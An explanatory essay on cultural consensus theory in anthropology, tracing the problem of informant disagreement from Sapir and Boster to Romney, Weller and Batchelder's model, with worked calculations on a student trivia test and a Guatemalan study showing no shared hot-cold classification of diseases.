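# Cultural Consensus Theory and Testing Whether a Group Shares a Value

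## How anthropologists came to see culture as unevenly distributed

Cultural consensus theory is a family of statistical models that anthropologists use to study what members of a group have in common. A researcher asks a number of people the same questions and measures how often each pair gives the same answers. The researcher then uses that pattern to estimate whether the group has a single shared set of answers, what those answers are, and how closely each person matches them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced the approach to anthropologists in *Culture as Consensus* (1986).

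The problem that cultural consensus theory addresses is older than its statistics. Ethnographies, the books in which anthropologists describe a way of life, often say that a people values something, such as generosity or obedience in children. The author may have lived there for two years and be right, but a reader who has only the book cannot tell whether the claim rests on fifty conversations or one, or whether the author ever met the people who would have disagreed.

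A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a certain illness comes from cold air. A value is something a person holds to be important or right. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and enforce with approval or blame. An informant is a person whose answers a researcher uses as evidence about a group's beliefs or values. People can follow a norm all their lives without sharing the value behind it, so an informant who describes the norm correctly may reveal nothing about his own view.

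### A few informants for a whole people

For much of the twentieth century, anthropologists wrote as if a few well-chosen informants could speak for everyone. Even researchers who were careful about method did this. In the 1950s and 1960s, some of them borrowed techniques from linguistics to work out exactly how related words, such as kinship terms, differ in meaning. As Gatewood (2012) recalls in *Cultural Models, Consensus Analysis, and the Social Organization of Knowledge*, they generalised from a handful of key informants and treated the whole society as agreeing completely on what the words meant.

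Their idea of culture made this easy. In 1957 Ward Goodenough had defined a society's culture as whatever a person has to know or believe to behave acceptably to its members, in any role they accept for one of themselves. Boster, in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, dates the start of cognitive anthropology to that definition. The definition treats culture as something like a grammar and doesn't specify how many people have it.

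A generation earlier, the linguist and anthropologist Edward Sapir had pointed out in *Cultural Anthropology and Psychiatry* (1932) that many general statements in ethnographies rest on the word of a few people, or of one. Sometimes this does no harm. Any Haida adult, on the islands off British Columbia, could have told a visitor that the Haida were divided into Eagles and Ravens, and that people had to marry outside their own division. But Franz Boas, the leading American anthropologist of the day, had relied on a single man for his published account of how the Bella Coola, on the mainland coast, pictured the universe as five worlds, one above the other. No neighbouring people had anything closely like it. With only one informant, there was no way to tell whether this was the religion of the Bella Coola, one man's elaboration of something simpler, or his own invention.

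Sapir did not think that checking with a second informant would settle the matter. He imagined two neighbours, both registered in the same municipal ward. One owns a house there, knows the officials and thinks of the ward as a fact of life, like the weather. The other has never heard that the town has wards. Sapir held that on this small point the two men differ in culture as much as an Italian and a Turk, and he called the anthropologist's concept of culture "something of a statistical fiction".

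In a 1938 essay, Sapir recalled reading J. Owen Dorsey's nineteenth-century monograph on the Omaha as a student. It had disturbed him that Dorsey stated a custom on good authority and then added, "Two Crows denies this." Anthropologists remember the problem by that phrase. Sapir came to think that Dorsey had been ahead of his time in reporting the disagreement instead of deciding who was right and printing only that version.

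The usual reason for expecting members of a society to think alike was that they could not otherwise live together. Anthony Wallace disputed this in his 1961 book on culture and personality, where he contrasted two pictures of society. In the "replication of uniformity," each generation passes the same beliefs and motives to the next, and social order follows from likeness. In the "organization of diversity," people with different beliefs and motives still coordinate. They need complementary expectations to do this but not common beliefs, as Aunger puts it in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (1999). A shopkeeper and a customer can do business for years with different ideas of a fair price, provided each can predict what the other will do. If Wallace was right, the fact that a society runs smoothly is poor evidence that its members share a value.

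Another argument was that no one person could remember a whole culture. John Roberts, who described culture as a store of information, wrote in 1964 that no tribal culture is "sufficiently small in inventory to be stored in one brain". D'Andrade (1981), in *The Cultural Part of Cognition*, tried to estimate how much one person learns. He counted in chunks, pieces of information that short-term memory can each hold as one item. Earlier research had estimated that master-level chess and a reasonable command of a language each require about 50,000 chunks, so he thought several hundred thousand was a conservative figure for everything a typical adult has learned from the culture. The time available for learning limits the total. Twenty years of sixteen-hour days contain about seven million minutes, so a person who knew ten million chunks by the age of twenty would have had to learn more than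 one a minute without a break.

D'Andrade guessed that a whole society might hold a hundred to ten thousand times as much knowledge as any one member. He called these estimates highly conjectural, and they are not quite consistent. He gives a total of a few million to ten billion chunks, but his own factors imply more at both ends. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion that people must divide up what there is to know.

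The memory argument, however, applies more to skills and facts than to values. A list of what a people holds important might be short enough for every member to remember, but knowing the brain's capacity would not establish whether they agree on it.

In a 1975 article on diversity within cultures, Pertti and Gretel Pelto objected to theories that treated differences among the members of a community as noise around a standard pattern. They argued that every community contains such differences, and that a theory that leaves them out would have trouble explaining how people adapt and how customs change. In 1987 D'Andrade wrote, in a passage that Aunger quotes, of "a minor scandal at the heart of the study of culture", because anthropologists defined culture as shared knowledge and belief but found considerable disagreement about most things whenever they studied an actual group. Some anthropologists,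 including Aunger, would rather define culture by how people acquire it than by how many share it. Those who kept the older definition needed a way to test, in each case, whether a group's members did share the knowledge or belief in question.

### Samoa, and the accuracy of informants

In 1983, the question of how anthropologists know what they claim reached a much larger public when Derek Freeman's *Margaret Mead and Samoa* attacked one of the most widely read ethnographies. Mead had described Samoan adolescence in the 1920s as easy, with little fuss about sex before marriage. Freeman described a strict society that prized a girl's virginity. The two experienced fieldworkers directly contradicted each other about a value. But they had worked on different islands and years apart, and Mead had talked largely with adolescent girls while Freeman moved among chiefs, so it is possible that both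 reported their informants' views accurately and that the informants disagreed.

Romney and colleagues discuss the Samoan dispute alongside an older one over Tepoztlán, a Mexican village that Robert Redfield had found harmonious and Oscar Lewis had found full of suspicion. Without taking sides in either dispute, they argue that anthropologists underestimate how much ethnographers select and shape their data, and that the discipline had no objective measure of how much confidence a description deserved.

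Asking more people helps only if their answers are reasonably accurate. In *The Problem of Informant Accuracy*, Bernard, Killworth and colleagues (1984) reviewed studies that had checked people's reports of past events and behaviour, many of them against independent records, and concluded that about half of what informants report is probably incorrect in some way. In one of several experiments by the reviewers themselves, deaf owners of teletype machines around Washington ranked the people they communicated with, and 25 of them then logged their traffic for three weeks. The person they had contacted most was among the top four in their ranking only 52% of the time. In another study, 217 of 736 people who had neither registered nor voted in the 1976 American election, according to election records, told interviewers that they had voted.

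A researcher interested in values might ask about attitudes to avoid these failures to report behaviour, but the answers would then be harder to check. A claim to have voted can be compared with voting records, but there is no equivalent record for the opinion that abortion is wrong or that ancestral spirits are easily provoked. Bernard and colleagues see little to do with such an answer except accept it and test whether it is stable and whether it predicts anything.

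Observing people's behavior does not provide the missing check either. The review describes a study by Richard La Pierre, who drove 10,000 miles around the United States with a Chinese couple between 1930 and 1932. Only one of 67 hotels and none of 184 restaurants turned them away. When La Pierre later wrote to the same establishments asking whether they would accept Chinese guests, 92% answered no. The replies and the visits would have led to opposite conclusions about whether American innkeepers valued excluding Chinese travellers.

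The remaining option is to compare informants with one another, and the review contains evidence both for and against relying on that. In rural Mexico, community leaders agreed with each other about public facts, such as when the electricity had arrived, and they were right. They agreed very little about what share of the local people customarily ate eggs, which nobody could observe directly, and their answers were poor. In these cases, agreement and accuracy went together. But in another experiment, researchers asked people leaving restaurants that had no waiters what the waiters and waitresses had been wearing. The diners agreed much more about the waiters than about the waitresses. Their agreement about the waiters was worthless as evidence about those restaurants, but it was rather good evidence that the diners shared a picture of what waiters wear.

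In *A. Kimball Romney*, a memoir of her former teacher, Weller (2024) writes that Romney and his colleagues returned to the problem of faulty recall and found that the errors were regular. People's memories of a particular occasion matched what usually happened better than they matched the occasion itself, and the usual pattern is generally what social scientists want to know. Romney also reanalysed the data that Bernard's group had collected and could use the reliability of people's answers to predict their accuracy. This suggested a way to judge informants without an outside record, though in this case he had one to check against.

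### Naming manioc among the Aguaruna

James Boster had faced the harder case, in which no such record exists. The Aguaruna live in the rainforest of northern Peru, and their staple crop is manioc, a shrub with a starchy root. They distinguish many varieties by name, and women do most of the growing. Boster led informants through gardens, stopped at each plant and asked in Aguaruna, "What kind of manioc is this?" Because he always asked the same question, he could compare two people's answers plant by plant. But he had no list of correct names. No botanist could have supplied one, because the right name for a variety is whatever the Aguaruna call it, and they did not all use the same name.

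He therefore compared informants' answers with each other. By this measure women knew more than men, as one would expect from the division of labour in the gardens. Women of the same kin and residential group also gave more similar answers than unrelated women did, which makes sense if a woman learns the names from the relatives she lives and gardens with.

Gatewood credits Boster with the insight that the pattern of agreement can distinguish several situations that a count of disagreements would not. Everyone may hold the same understanding. There may be one body of knowledge that experts have mastered better than novices. Subgroups may each have their own version, or people may differ at random. Agreement on the manioc names varied from expert to novice, and relatives also tended to agree with one another. *Ethnobotanical Change Among the Hotï*, a later study of plant knowledge in another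 South American people, sums up Boster's finding as a single shared model of manioc identification. The kin groups complicate that summary a little, because women had probably learned some of the departures from the common names at home, and a researcher who counted every departure as ignorance would have misjudged them.

An informant who disagrees with everybody may not know the names, but she may also know a different set of names perfectly well, just as Two Crows may have had his own settled version of Omaha custom. Boster was largely able to distinguish these cases by testing informants a second time. A person who guesses will often give different answers on the retest, whereas a person with private but firm names for the plants will repeat them. He found that informants' agreement with others on the first test correlated strongly with their own consistency between the two tests.

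If most of the dissenters had been experts in a rival scheme, they would have given consistent answers from one test to the next while still disagreeing with their neighbours, and the correlation would have been weak. The correlation describes informants in general, so a few of them could still have been consistent dissenters.

People can also agree without learning from one another, because some distinctions in the world are obvious. Boster, Brent Berlin and John O'Neill laid bird specimens out on long tables and asked Aguaruna and Huambisa informants to name each one. The birds that informants tended to give the same name were mostly ones that zoologists class as close relatives. The match was stronger for birds such as hawks, toucans and woodpeckers than for songbirds, the order that diversified most recently. Boster reports their conclusion that different peoples classify living things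 alike only to the extent that the natural order is clear. This explanation works less well for the names of manioc varieties. People may be able to see that two varieties differ, but they can't tell from a plant's appearance what their neighbours call it, so two women who give it the same name have almost certainly learned that name from a common source.

Boster concluded that informants who agreed more with others knew more about manioc. He wrote that the retest "helped confirm the inference of cultural knowledge from consensus". Romney and colleagues accepted the inference and set out to derive it mathematically.

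## The consensus model, worked through on a test with known answers

Romney and colleagues tested their model on questions whose answers they already knew. They took 40 general-knowledge questions of medium difficulty from a collection that two psychologists had compiled for memory research, and turned each into a true-or-false statement. One true statement was that Albany is the capital of New York, and one false statement was that Buenos Aires is the capital of Brazil. 41 students completed the questionnaire in the student union of the University of California, Irvine. The researchers used only the responses to estimate how much each student knew and which statements were true, then compared these estimates with the official answers.

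Romney and colleagues offered the trivia quiz only as an illustration, but its known answers allowed them to check the model's results, which was impossible with Boster's manioc plants.

Each question or statement in such a questionnaire is an item. The answer key is the set of answers, one per item, that the model attributes to the group. An informant's cultural competence is the probability that he or she knows the group's answer to an item rather than having to guess it. At the start, the researcher knows neither the answer key nor any informant's competence.

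### What the model takes for granted

Romney and colleagues assume that a single answer key applies to all informants, that informants answer independently of one another, and that all items are equally difficult, meaning an informant is as likely to know the answer to one item as to any other.

Independence means that two students' answers resemble each other only because both tend to match the answer key. It is not enough that the students did not confer. Two good students would mostly match the key, so their answers would be strongly correlated. But each mistake would be an unlucky guess, unrelated to the other student's mistakes. If a teacher marked their answers right or wrong, the two sets of marks should therefore show almost no correlation. Popular mistakes violate this assumption, and so do lessons that only some people share, such as the manioc names that Aguaruna women probably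 learned at home.

The assumption that all items are equally difficult is false for almost any real questionnaire. Romney and colleagues report that even fairly large differences in difficulty did little harm in simulations, but they advise against relying much on the recovered answer to any particular item, because a few items may be quite unlike the rest. Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, sketch a version of the model that gives each item its own level of easiness, which adds one unknown per item.

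The model also cannot represent a person who firmly holds different answers. Competence runs from 0, for someone who guesses every time, to 1, for someone who knows every answer. A consistent dissenter, as Two Crows may have been, could agree with his neighbours less often than someone who answered by tossing a coin, and his competence would then have to be below zero.

### Estimating what each person knows

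Let D stand for an informant's competence and L for the number of possible answers to an item, which is two in a true-false test. With probability D the informant knows the answer. Otherwise he guesses, and a guess is right one time in L. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

D + (1 − D)/L

An informant with a competence of 0.7 on a test with five options per item would know 70% of the answers and correctly guess a fifth of the remaining 30%, for a total of 76% correct. On a true-false test, the same informant would get 85%.

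A teacher who has the answer key can reverse this calculation. If T is the share of items a student got right, the student's competence is (LT − 1)/(L − 1), which is 2T − 1 in a true-false test. A student with 36 right answers out of 40 has a T of 0.9 and a competence of 0.8. Testing agencies routinely use this correction for guessing.

An anthropologist without a key cannot calculate T, but she can count how often two informants give the same answer. Call their competences Dᵢ and Dⱼ. With probability DᵢDⱼ both know the answer, and then they are certain to match. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, and a guess coincides with the other person's answer, whatever that is, one time in L. The probability of a match is therefore

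DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

Romney and colleagues derive the same formula by adding up the cases: both know the answer, one knows it and the other guesses it correctly (which can happen in two ways), or both guess and happen to choose the same answer.

Now let M be the share of items on which the two informants actually matched. Putting M in place of the probability and rearranging gives

(LM − 1)/(L − 1) = DᵢDⱼ

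This equation has the same form as the teacher's correction for guessing. In a true-false test the left side is 2M − 1, which a researcher can calculate from two answer sheets without knowing any of the correct answers. The right side is the product of the two informants' competences. One equation cannot be solved because it has two unknowns, but three informants form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns.

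To show the calculation on a small scale, Romney and colleagues picked out two strong and two weak students from the 41. Three of them, numbers 2, 5 and 9, are enough for a solution by hand. Students 2 and 5 gave the same answer to 27 of the 40 items, a match rate of 0.675, which comes to 0.35 after the correction for guessing. Students 2 and 9 matched on 25 items, for a corrected value of 0.25, and students 5 and 9 matched on 34, for 0.70. So:

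D₂ × D₅ = 0.35

D₂ × D₉ = 0.25

D₅ × D₉ = 0.70

Multiplying 0.35 by 0.25 and dividing by 0.70 cancels the competences of students 5 and 9 and leaves D₂² = 0.125, so student 2's competence, D₂, is about 0.35. Dividing 0.35 and 0.25 by D₂ gives competences of about 0.99 for student 5 and 0.71 for student 9.

The square root of 0.125 could also be −0.35. All three competences would then be negative, their products would be the same, and the students would be wrong more often than right. Batchelder and Romney prove more generally that if an answer key fits a set of responses, the key with every answer reversed fits them equally well. Taking the positive root means assuming that most informants do better than chance, and the pattern of agreement cannot confirm that assumption.

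According to the official answers, student 2 had a competence of 0.35, exactly as calculated. But students 5 and 9 each got 36 items right, so both should have come out at 0.80. The calculation gave them different competences because student 5 happened to match student 2 on two more items than student 9 did. With only three people, a chance difference of two items is enough to make one of two equally good students look near-perfect and the other merely decent.

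Adding people reduces the effect of such accidents but can make the equations inconsistent. Student 29, the other weak one, had corrected match values of 0.10 with student 2, 0.05 with student 5 and 0.15 with student 9. Dividing each value by the competence already calculated for the other student gives three different answers for student 29's competence (0.28, 0.05 and 0.21). Four people form six pairs, so there are six equations for four unknowns, and because guessing produces more matches in some pairs than in others, no set of competences satisfies all six.

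The least-squares estimates are the competences that come closest to fitting all the pairs. For any proposed set of competences, a computer can take the difference between each pair's corrected match value and the product of their two competences, square it, and add up the squares. The estimates are the set with the smallest total. A pairing with a knowledgeable informant influences the result more than a pairing with a guesser, which is why the estimate for student 29 is closer to 0.05 than to 0.28.

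Statisticians already had a procedure for this kind of problem, factor analysis, which explains a table of correlations by a small number of underlying quantities, or factors. Psychologists normally apply it to test items, for example to see whether arithmetic and vocabulary questions both draw on some general ability. Romney and colleagues applied it to people, arranging the corrected match values in an agreement matrix, a table with a row and a column for every informant, and fitting a single factor to it. The factor corresponds to the shared answer key, and each person's competence is their loading, the number expressing how strongly they are related to the factor. The procedure ignores the table's diagonal, which compares each informant with himself or herself, because that agreement is perfect however little the informant knows.

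| Student | By hand, three students | Fitted to four students | Fitted to all 41 | From the official answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 29 | – | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Adding the fourth student, who knows almost none of the answers, already brings students 5 and 9 closer together, and with all 41 students included, the two are almost equal.

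The full group forms 820 pairs, for only 41 unknowns. Across the group, the competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the official answers. Romney and colleagues also tried the method on two multiple-choice examinations at their university. The correlation was 0.978 for 60 students of the history of psychology and 0.89 for 35 students of the psychology of humour. These good results show that the method can recover knowledge when people have it, but all three tests concerned matters of fact that the students had met in books, in lectures or on television.

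Batchelder and Romney checked the arithmetic separately with simulated informants, whose true competences they could set. In each run, ten informants answered 50 items. Five had one level of competence, and the other five had either the same level or a different one. They ran each of 15 combinations of levels 100 times, and the average estimate was always within 0.02 of the true value. The individual estimates varied barely more than they would have if the researchers had known the answer key. But the simulated informants were built to obey all the model's assumptions, so the exercise didn't test how the model works for people who violate them.

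Before trusting any of these numbers, a researcher must check that one factor describes the agreement matrix well enough for a single answer key to be plausible. In the students' data, the largest factor was about five times the size of the next.

### Recovering the answers

Once the researcher has estimates of competence, she can use them to work out the key. Suppose that two informants, with competences of 0.8 and 0.2, both mark a statement as true. Before seeing their answers, the researcher gives "true" and "false" an even chance. In a true-false test, a competence of 0.8 means a 0.9 probability of answering correctly, and a competence of 0.2 means a probability of 0.6. If the statement is true, both informants are right, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. If it is false, both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a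 probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the statement is true:

0.54/(0.54 + 0.04) = 0.93

If the weaker informant had marked the statement false, the same calculation would have given 0.86. The stronger informant's answer alone would give 0.90, so the weaker informant's answer changes the estimate only a little in either direction.

With more informants, the calculation reduces to a weighted vote. Each informant's weight is ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)], the natural logarithm of the odds that he answers a true-false item correctly. The researcher adds the weights of everyone who answered "true" and subtracts the weights of everyone who answered "false". If the total is above zero, the key has "true". An informant with a competence of 0.8 has a weight of about 2.2 and one with a competence of 0.2 has a weight of about 0.4, so it takes six of the weaker informants to outvote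 one of the stronger.

When all informants are equally competent, their answers get equal weight, as in an ordinary majority vote. The two methods also usually agree in large groups. They differ most when the group is small and its members know very different amounts, because one or two knowledgeable people can then outweigh a majority. Batchelder and Romney report that in simulations of small groups with unequal competences, the weighted vote did better than a simple majority in every case.

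In a small real example, the weighted vote recovered 37 of the 40 official answers from the four students' responses. On 30 items the students were unanimous or split three to one, and a simple majority would have given the same answers, all correct. On the other ten they split two to two, so a majority vote could not decide. Tossing a coin would have got about five of these right, and weighting by competence got seven right.

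Most of that success came from student 5, whose weight almost exactly equalled the combined weight of the other three. Student 5's answer therefore prevailed on every item unless all three of the others disagreed with it. That happened once, and the model favoured the three with a probability of 0.5001. They were right, so the recovered key is student 5's answer sheet with one correction, and it scored 37 where student 5 had scored 36. With four people, the model mainly identified the most knowledgeable one without access to the answers. That is useful to an anthropologist who can interview only a few people, but it is far from a finding about a group.

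The probabilities attached to the answers were also less reliable than they look. Twenty-eight items had a probability of 0.99 or more, and all 28 recovered answers were correct. But on three others, students 2 and 5 said "true" and students 9 and 29 said "false". The calculation gave "true" a probability of 0.82 on each, and two of the three statements were false. The formula treats the estimated competences as exact, and the estimate for student 5 was too high. Competences calculated from the official answers would have given a probability of only about 0.55.

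The method recovered 39 of the 40 answers from the responses of all 41 students. The exception was a statement that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus in the film, which most of the students marked as true, although Kirk Douglas played the part. Nearly all the probabilities for the 41 students were so close to 0 or 1 that they were no longer informative, so a researcher without the official answers would probably have had no reason to doubt the answer about Burton. Romney and colleagues admit that nothing protects completely against such errors.

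The mistake may also have slightly inflated the students' competences, which averaged 0.54 when estimated from agreement and 0.49 when calculated from the official answers. Students who agree on a wrong answer get the same credit as students who agree on a right one, and Romney and colleagues think the Spartacus item probably explains part of the difference. The item could explain the whole difference only if every student had been wrong.

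Whether Burton counts as a mistake depends on what the researcher wants to know. The answer is wrong as film history but correct as an account of what these students believed about the film. Some of the official answers that the method did recover are also factually wrong. The official answer to whether Nero fiddled while Rome burned is "true", although the story is a legend and the fiddle did not yet exist. The official answer to whether Vesuvius destroyed a city called Herculaneum is "false", because whoever wrote the question had Pompeii in mind, although the eruption buried both. On these items the model reproduced what educated Americans had learned to say. An anthropologist studying beliefs would want that result, as long as she does not treat the recovered answers as facts.

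The weights, too, are easier to justify for some subjects than for others. Giving more weight to people who know more makes sense when the question is which statements in a quiz are true. But when the question is what people consider important, an informant with a low competence score may be well informed and care about different things, and the weighted vote would still give that person less say than an ordinary vote would.

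### Informants who say yes too often

All these calculations assume that a person who does not know the answer is equally likely to say "true" or "false". But many people have a response bias, a tendency to give one kind of answer, such as "yes", whatever the question. People who share this bias can agree even if they have nothing else in common.

The effect can be large. If several informants know nothing but say "true" to nine statements out of ten, any two of them will both say "true" 81% of the time and both say "false" 1% of the time, so they match on 82% of the items. Correcting for guessing reduces that to 0.64, which gives each informant an estimated competence of 0.8.

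Batchelder and Romney show that replacing the match rate with the covariance of two people's answers avoids this error. The covariance is the share of items to which both said "true", minus the share expected if their answers were unrelated. The imaginary informants each say "true" to 90% of the items, so if their answers were unrelated, both would be expected to say "true" to 81%. That is also the share to which both actually say "true", so their covariance is correctly zero.

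The same thing happens when informants have some knowledge. Let g be the probability that an informant says "true" when guessing. Faced with a true statement, the informant says "true" with probability D + (1 − D)g, and faced with a false one, with probability (1 − D)g. The difference between these is D, whatever the value of g. The covariance of two informants depends only on such differences, and its expected value is

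π(1 − π)DᵢDⱼ

where π is the share of items in the answer key whose answer is "true". Bias has dropped out of the formula, but π has come in, and a researcher who does not know the key does not know π either. If she assumes that half the answers are "true" when the real share is 30%, her estimates of competence will be about 8% too low. If the real share is only 10%, they will be 40% too low. Every informant's estimate shrinks by the same factor, however, so their order does not change.

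The match method has the opposite strengths. It doesn't require knowing π, but it fails when people are biased. Romney and colleagues suggest running both methods and comparing the results. A researcher can also bring π close to one half by choosing about half the items at random and wording them negatively.

Bias also matters when the researcher works out the answer key. If someone says "true" to almost everything, their "false" is much stronger evidence than their "true". For an informant with a competence of 0.5 who says "true" on nine guesses out of ten, a "true" roughly doubles the odds that the statement is true, while a "false" multiplies the odds that it is false by 11. The simple weighted vote counts the two answers equally.

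The Irvine students showed some bias when they guessed. Batchelder and Romney randomly divided 40 of them into ten sets of four and fitted the model to each set twice, once with an individual bias for every student and once without any. The model with bias fitted all ten sets. The model without it fitted significantly worse overall and failed outright in one set. On average the students said "true" on 54% of their guesses, but the estimates varied widely from one student to another. Some of that variation must be noise, since each estimate came from one student's 40 answers and those of the three others in the set. Allowing for bias had little effect on estimated competence, which averaged 0.56 with bias in the model and 0.54 by the match method.

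Weller and Mann (1997), in *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory*, examined the problem in 1,200 simulated data sets and in a set of elbow X-rays whose correct diagnoses were known from later follow-up. They found that the match method still gave accurate competences and diagnoses when the raters were biased, as long as they were highly competent. This makes sense, because people who know most of the answers seldom need to guess. The finding is less reassuring for a survey of values, where a researcher may ask whether one good thing after another is important and cannot assume in advance that the informants share an answer key. Later Bayesian versions of the model, which Batchelder, Anders and Oravecz (2018) describe in *Cultural Consensus Theory*, estimate the answers and the model's other unknowns together.

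### Ratings and rankings

The formal model described so far derives competence from assumptions about knowing and guessing. It works for true-false and multiple-choice items, and for questions that informants answer with a word or a short phrase, such as Boster's question about manioc plants. These short-answer questions are more efficient because two people seldom write the same word by chance. When Romney and colleagues repeated their quiz with blanks to fill in, one item gave results about as reliable as those from five true-false items.

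Questions about values often take another form, such as rating the importance of obedience from one to five or ranking ten virtues. It is hard to say what guessing would mean for such questions. Counting exact matches would also ignore that a rating of four is closer to five than to one.

The informal model handles such data with fewer assumptions. The researcher correlates each pair of informants' answers across all the items, puts the correlations into an agreement matrix, and fits a single factor to it as before. The algebra has the same structure. If one person's ratings correlate at 0.8 with the group's and another's correlate at 0.5, and nothing else connects the two people, their ratings will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The formal and informal measures are also close when a researcher can calculate both. In a true-false test, the average correlation between informants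 is roughly the square of their average competence. The Irvine students had an average correlation of 0.30 and an average competence of 0.54, the square of which is 0.29.

Competence has a looser meaning in the informal model, where it describes how closely a person's answers follow the group's. A value of 0.7 does not mean that the person knows 70% of the answers. The answer key is an average of everyone's ratings, with more weight given to people closer to the group. A simple average, the counterpart of a majority vote, would count everyone equally and produce a figure for every item even if the informants had nothing in common. Fitting a factor first shows the researcher whether the informants agree enough for an average to be meaningful.

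Correlations hide one kind of disagreement because they compare the pattern of two people's ratings and disregard the level. If one informant gives obedience a five and curiosity a four, another gives them a two and a one, and the three-point gap holds for the whole list, their ratings correlate perfectly. Under the informal model, they would count as sharing an answer key, although one considers everything on the list important and the other hardly cares about any of it.

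## Disease beliefs in Guatemala: how the model shows that a belief is not shared

The students in Irvine had learned their answers from much the same schools, books and films, so it is not surprising that a single answer key fitted them. To test whether a group shares a belief, a researcher must also know what the results look like when it does not. Romney and colleagues included such a case in the same article, using Weller's interviews in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 people.

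Weller asked her informants to rank 27 diseases, including measles and arthritis, by how contagious they were and, separately, by how hot or cold a remedy they needed. Before each full ranking, informants divided the diseases into two groups, such as contagious and not contagious. Romney and colleagues analysed only these divisions, using the formal model.

The question about remedies came from a way of thinking common in Latin America. People class illnesses, foods and medicines as hot or cold, often regardless of their temperature, and treat a hot illness with a cold remedy or a cold illness with a hot one. Most researchers now think the system combines medicine the Spanish brought from Europe with an older Mesoamerican idea of a universe made of opposites.

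Ethnographers have long treated the hot-cold system as a standard part of the region's culture. García-Hernández, Vargas-Guadarrama and Vibrans (2023), in *Academic history, domains and distribution of the hot-cold system in Mexico*, reviewed 101 academic publications along with official monographs and found the system documented among 56 indigenous groups, 81% of Mexico's total. They also cite studies that record it among the Quiché of Guatemala. A review of this kind can include a group on the basis of one source, so it cannot show whether two members of the group would put the same illness in the same class. According to Romney and colleagues, many writers had assumed that people share hot-cold classifications as they share ideas about contagion.

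### The same diseases, sorted twice

| | Contagious or not | Hot or cold remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Informants | 24 | 23 |
| Share of variance, first four factors | .69, .08, .05, .03 | .23, .20, .10, .10 |
| First factor divided by second | about 9 | about 1.2 |
| Informants with negative scores | 0 | 11 |
| Average correlation between informants | .69 | .13 |
| Diseases on which everyone agreed | 9 | 0 |

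For contagion, one factor accounted for most of the variation in the agreement matrix and the rest were tiny. The informants' average competence was 0.82, far above the students' 0.54. For hot and cold, the two largest factors were almost equal, and nearly half the informants had negative scores on the first.

The informants agreed more about contagion than about remedies. All 24 said that measles was contagious, but they split 13 to 10 on its remedy. All 24 also said that diabetes and arthritis were not contagious, but they split 12 to 11 on the remedy for diabetes and 17 to 6 on the remedy for arthritis. The published counts imply that two informants chosen at random gave the same answer 84% of the time on contagion and about 56% of the time on remedies. Answers chosen by coin toss would have matched 50% of the time.

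The contagion results rule out some simple explanations for the lack of consensus on hot and cold. People in this town could evidently sort a list of diseases, and the method could detect agreement when it existed.

A negative score means that a person's answers tend to run against the pattern the factor describes. Since 12 informants had positive scores and 11 had negative ones, the town might have contained two groups with opposing beliefs, each with its own answer key. Romney and colleagues checked this by analysing the 12 people with positive scores separately. If those 12 had shared a key, one factor should have dominated. Instead, the first four factors accounted for .24, .22, .14 and .13 of the variance, and some scores on the first were again negative. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no coherent set of shared beliefs about which diseases need hot or cold medicines.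 They do not report the same analysis for the other 11, who could still have shared a key.

The conclusion applies to the list as a whole, but the townspeople did agree about a few of the diseases. They split 20 to 3 on both rheumatism and allergies, with the majority putting the two in opposite classes. If everyone had been tossing a coin, a split that lopsided would occur for only about one disease in 2,000. On 13 of the 27 diseases, however, the townspeople split 13 to 10 or more evenly.

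### Sharing a rule without sharing its results

According to Romney and colleagues, data may not fit the model because the questions do not belong to a subject that the culture defines, because the informants do not share knowledge of it, or because something else has gone wrong. The Guatemalan figures cannot show which of these applies to hot and cold, but other research on the system suggests how people could believe in it and still classify diseases differently.

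*An ethnographic study of salt use and humoral concepts* (Barker, Guerra and colleagues, 2017) summarises a long argument among anthropologists about this variation. Holly Mathews found that people in one community in Oaxaca, Mexico, classified foods differently for different purposes. They classed white beans as hot when judging whether a meal was dangerous, but as cold when deciding how to calm a hot sexual state. An informant who can give only one answer must decide which purpose the researcher has in mind, so two people with identical beliefs could answer differently.

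In other accounts that Barker and colleagues describe, a food counts as cold because it relieved a hot condition. Classifications would then depend partly on what had worked in each household. García-Hernández and colleagues quote George Foster, who studied the Mexican village of Tzintzuntzan for decades. He found that villagers explained most of their illnesses, including those a doctor had treated, by looking back to hot and cold experiences. People who reason backwards from an illness to a chill or an overheated room do not need to agree beforehand on whether the disease itself is hot or cold.

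Ellen Messer, who worked among the Zapotec of Oaxaca, argued that people may classify individual items differently and still share the basic rules and a faith in the system. Weller's results are compatible with this, because she asked informants to classify 27 diseases as hot or cold and did not ask whether they accepted the system. A questionnaire with items about the principle, such as "An illness caused by cold needs a hot remedy", might have found strong agreement in the same town. Her results do count against the narrower claim that the townspeople agreed on which diseases were hot and which were cold. An ethnographer who published one informant's list as the town's would have misled readers about at least half of it.

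### Deciding whether one answer key fits

If informants resemble one another only because they share a single answer key, the agreement matrix should contain one large pattern and otherwise only small patterns produced by chance. Each pattern's eigenvalue measures its size, and the eigenvalue ratio is the largest eigenvalue divided by the second largest. Romney and colleagues asked only that the largest be "several times" the size of the second. Researchers have since adopted 3 as the usual minimum by custom. Unlike a significance threshold, this minimum does not correspond to a stated risk of being wrong, and a ratio of 2.9 differs little from one of 3.1.

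A good fit also requires no negative scores on the first factor, apart from an occasional one that chance can explain. Average competence should be reasonably high. Romney and colleagues think the assumptions probably fail if the average correlation between informants is much below 0.3, which corresponds to an average competence of about 0.55.

The students in Irvine only just met that last condition, although their eigenvalue ratio was over 5. A typical pair of them gave the same answer to only about 65% of the items. Their ratio was high because the first pattern in their answers was much larger than any other. The ratio measures how far agreement comes from a single source, and people can share a source while knowing rather little of what it contains.

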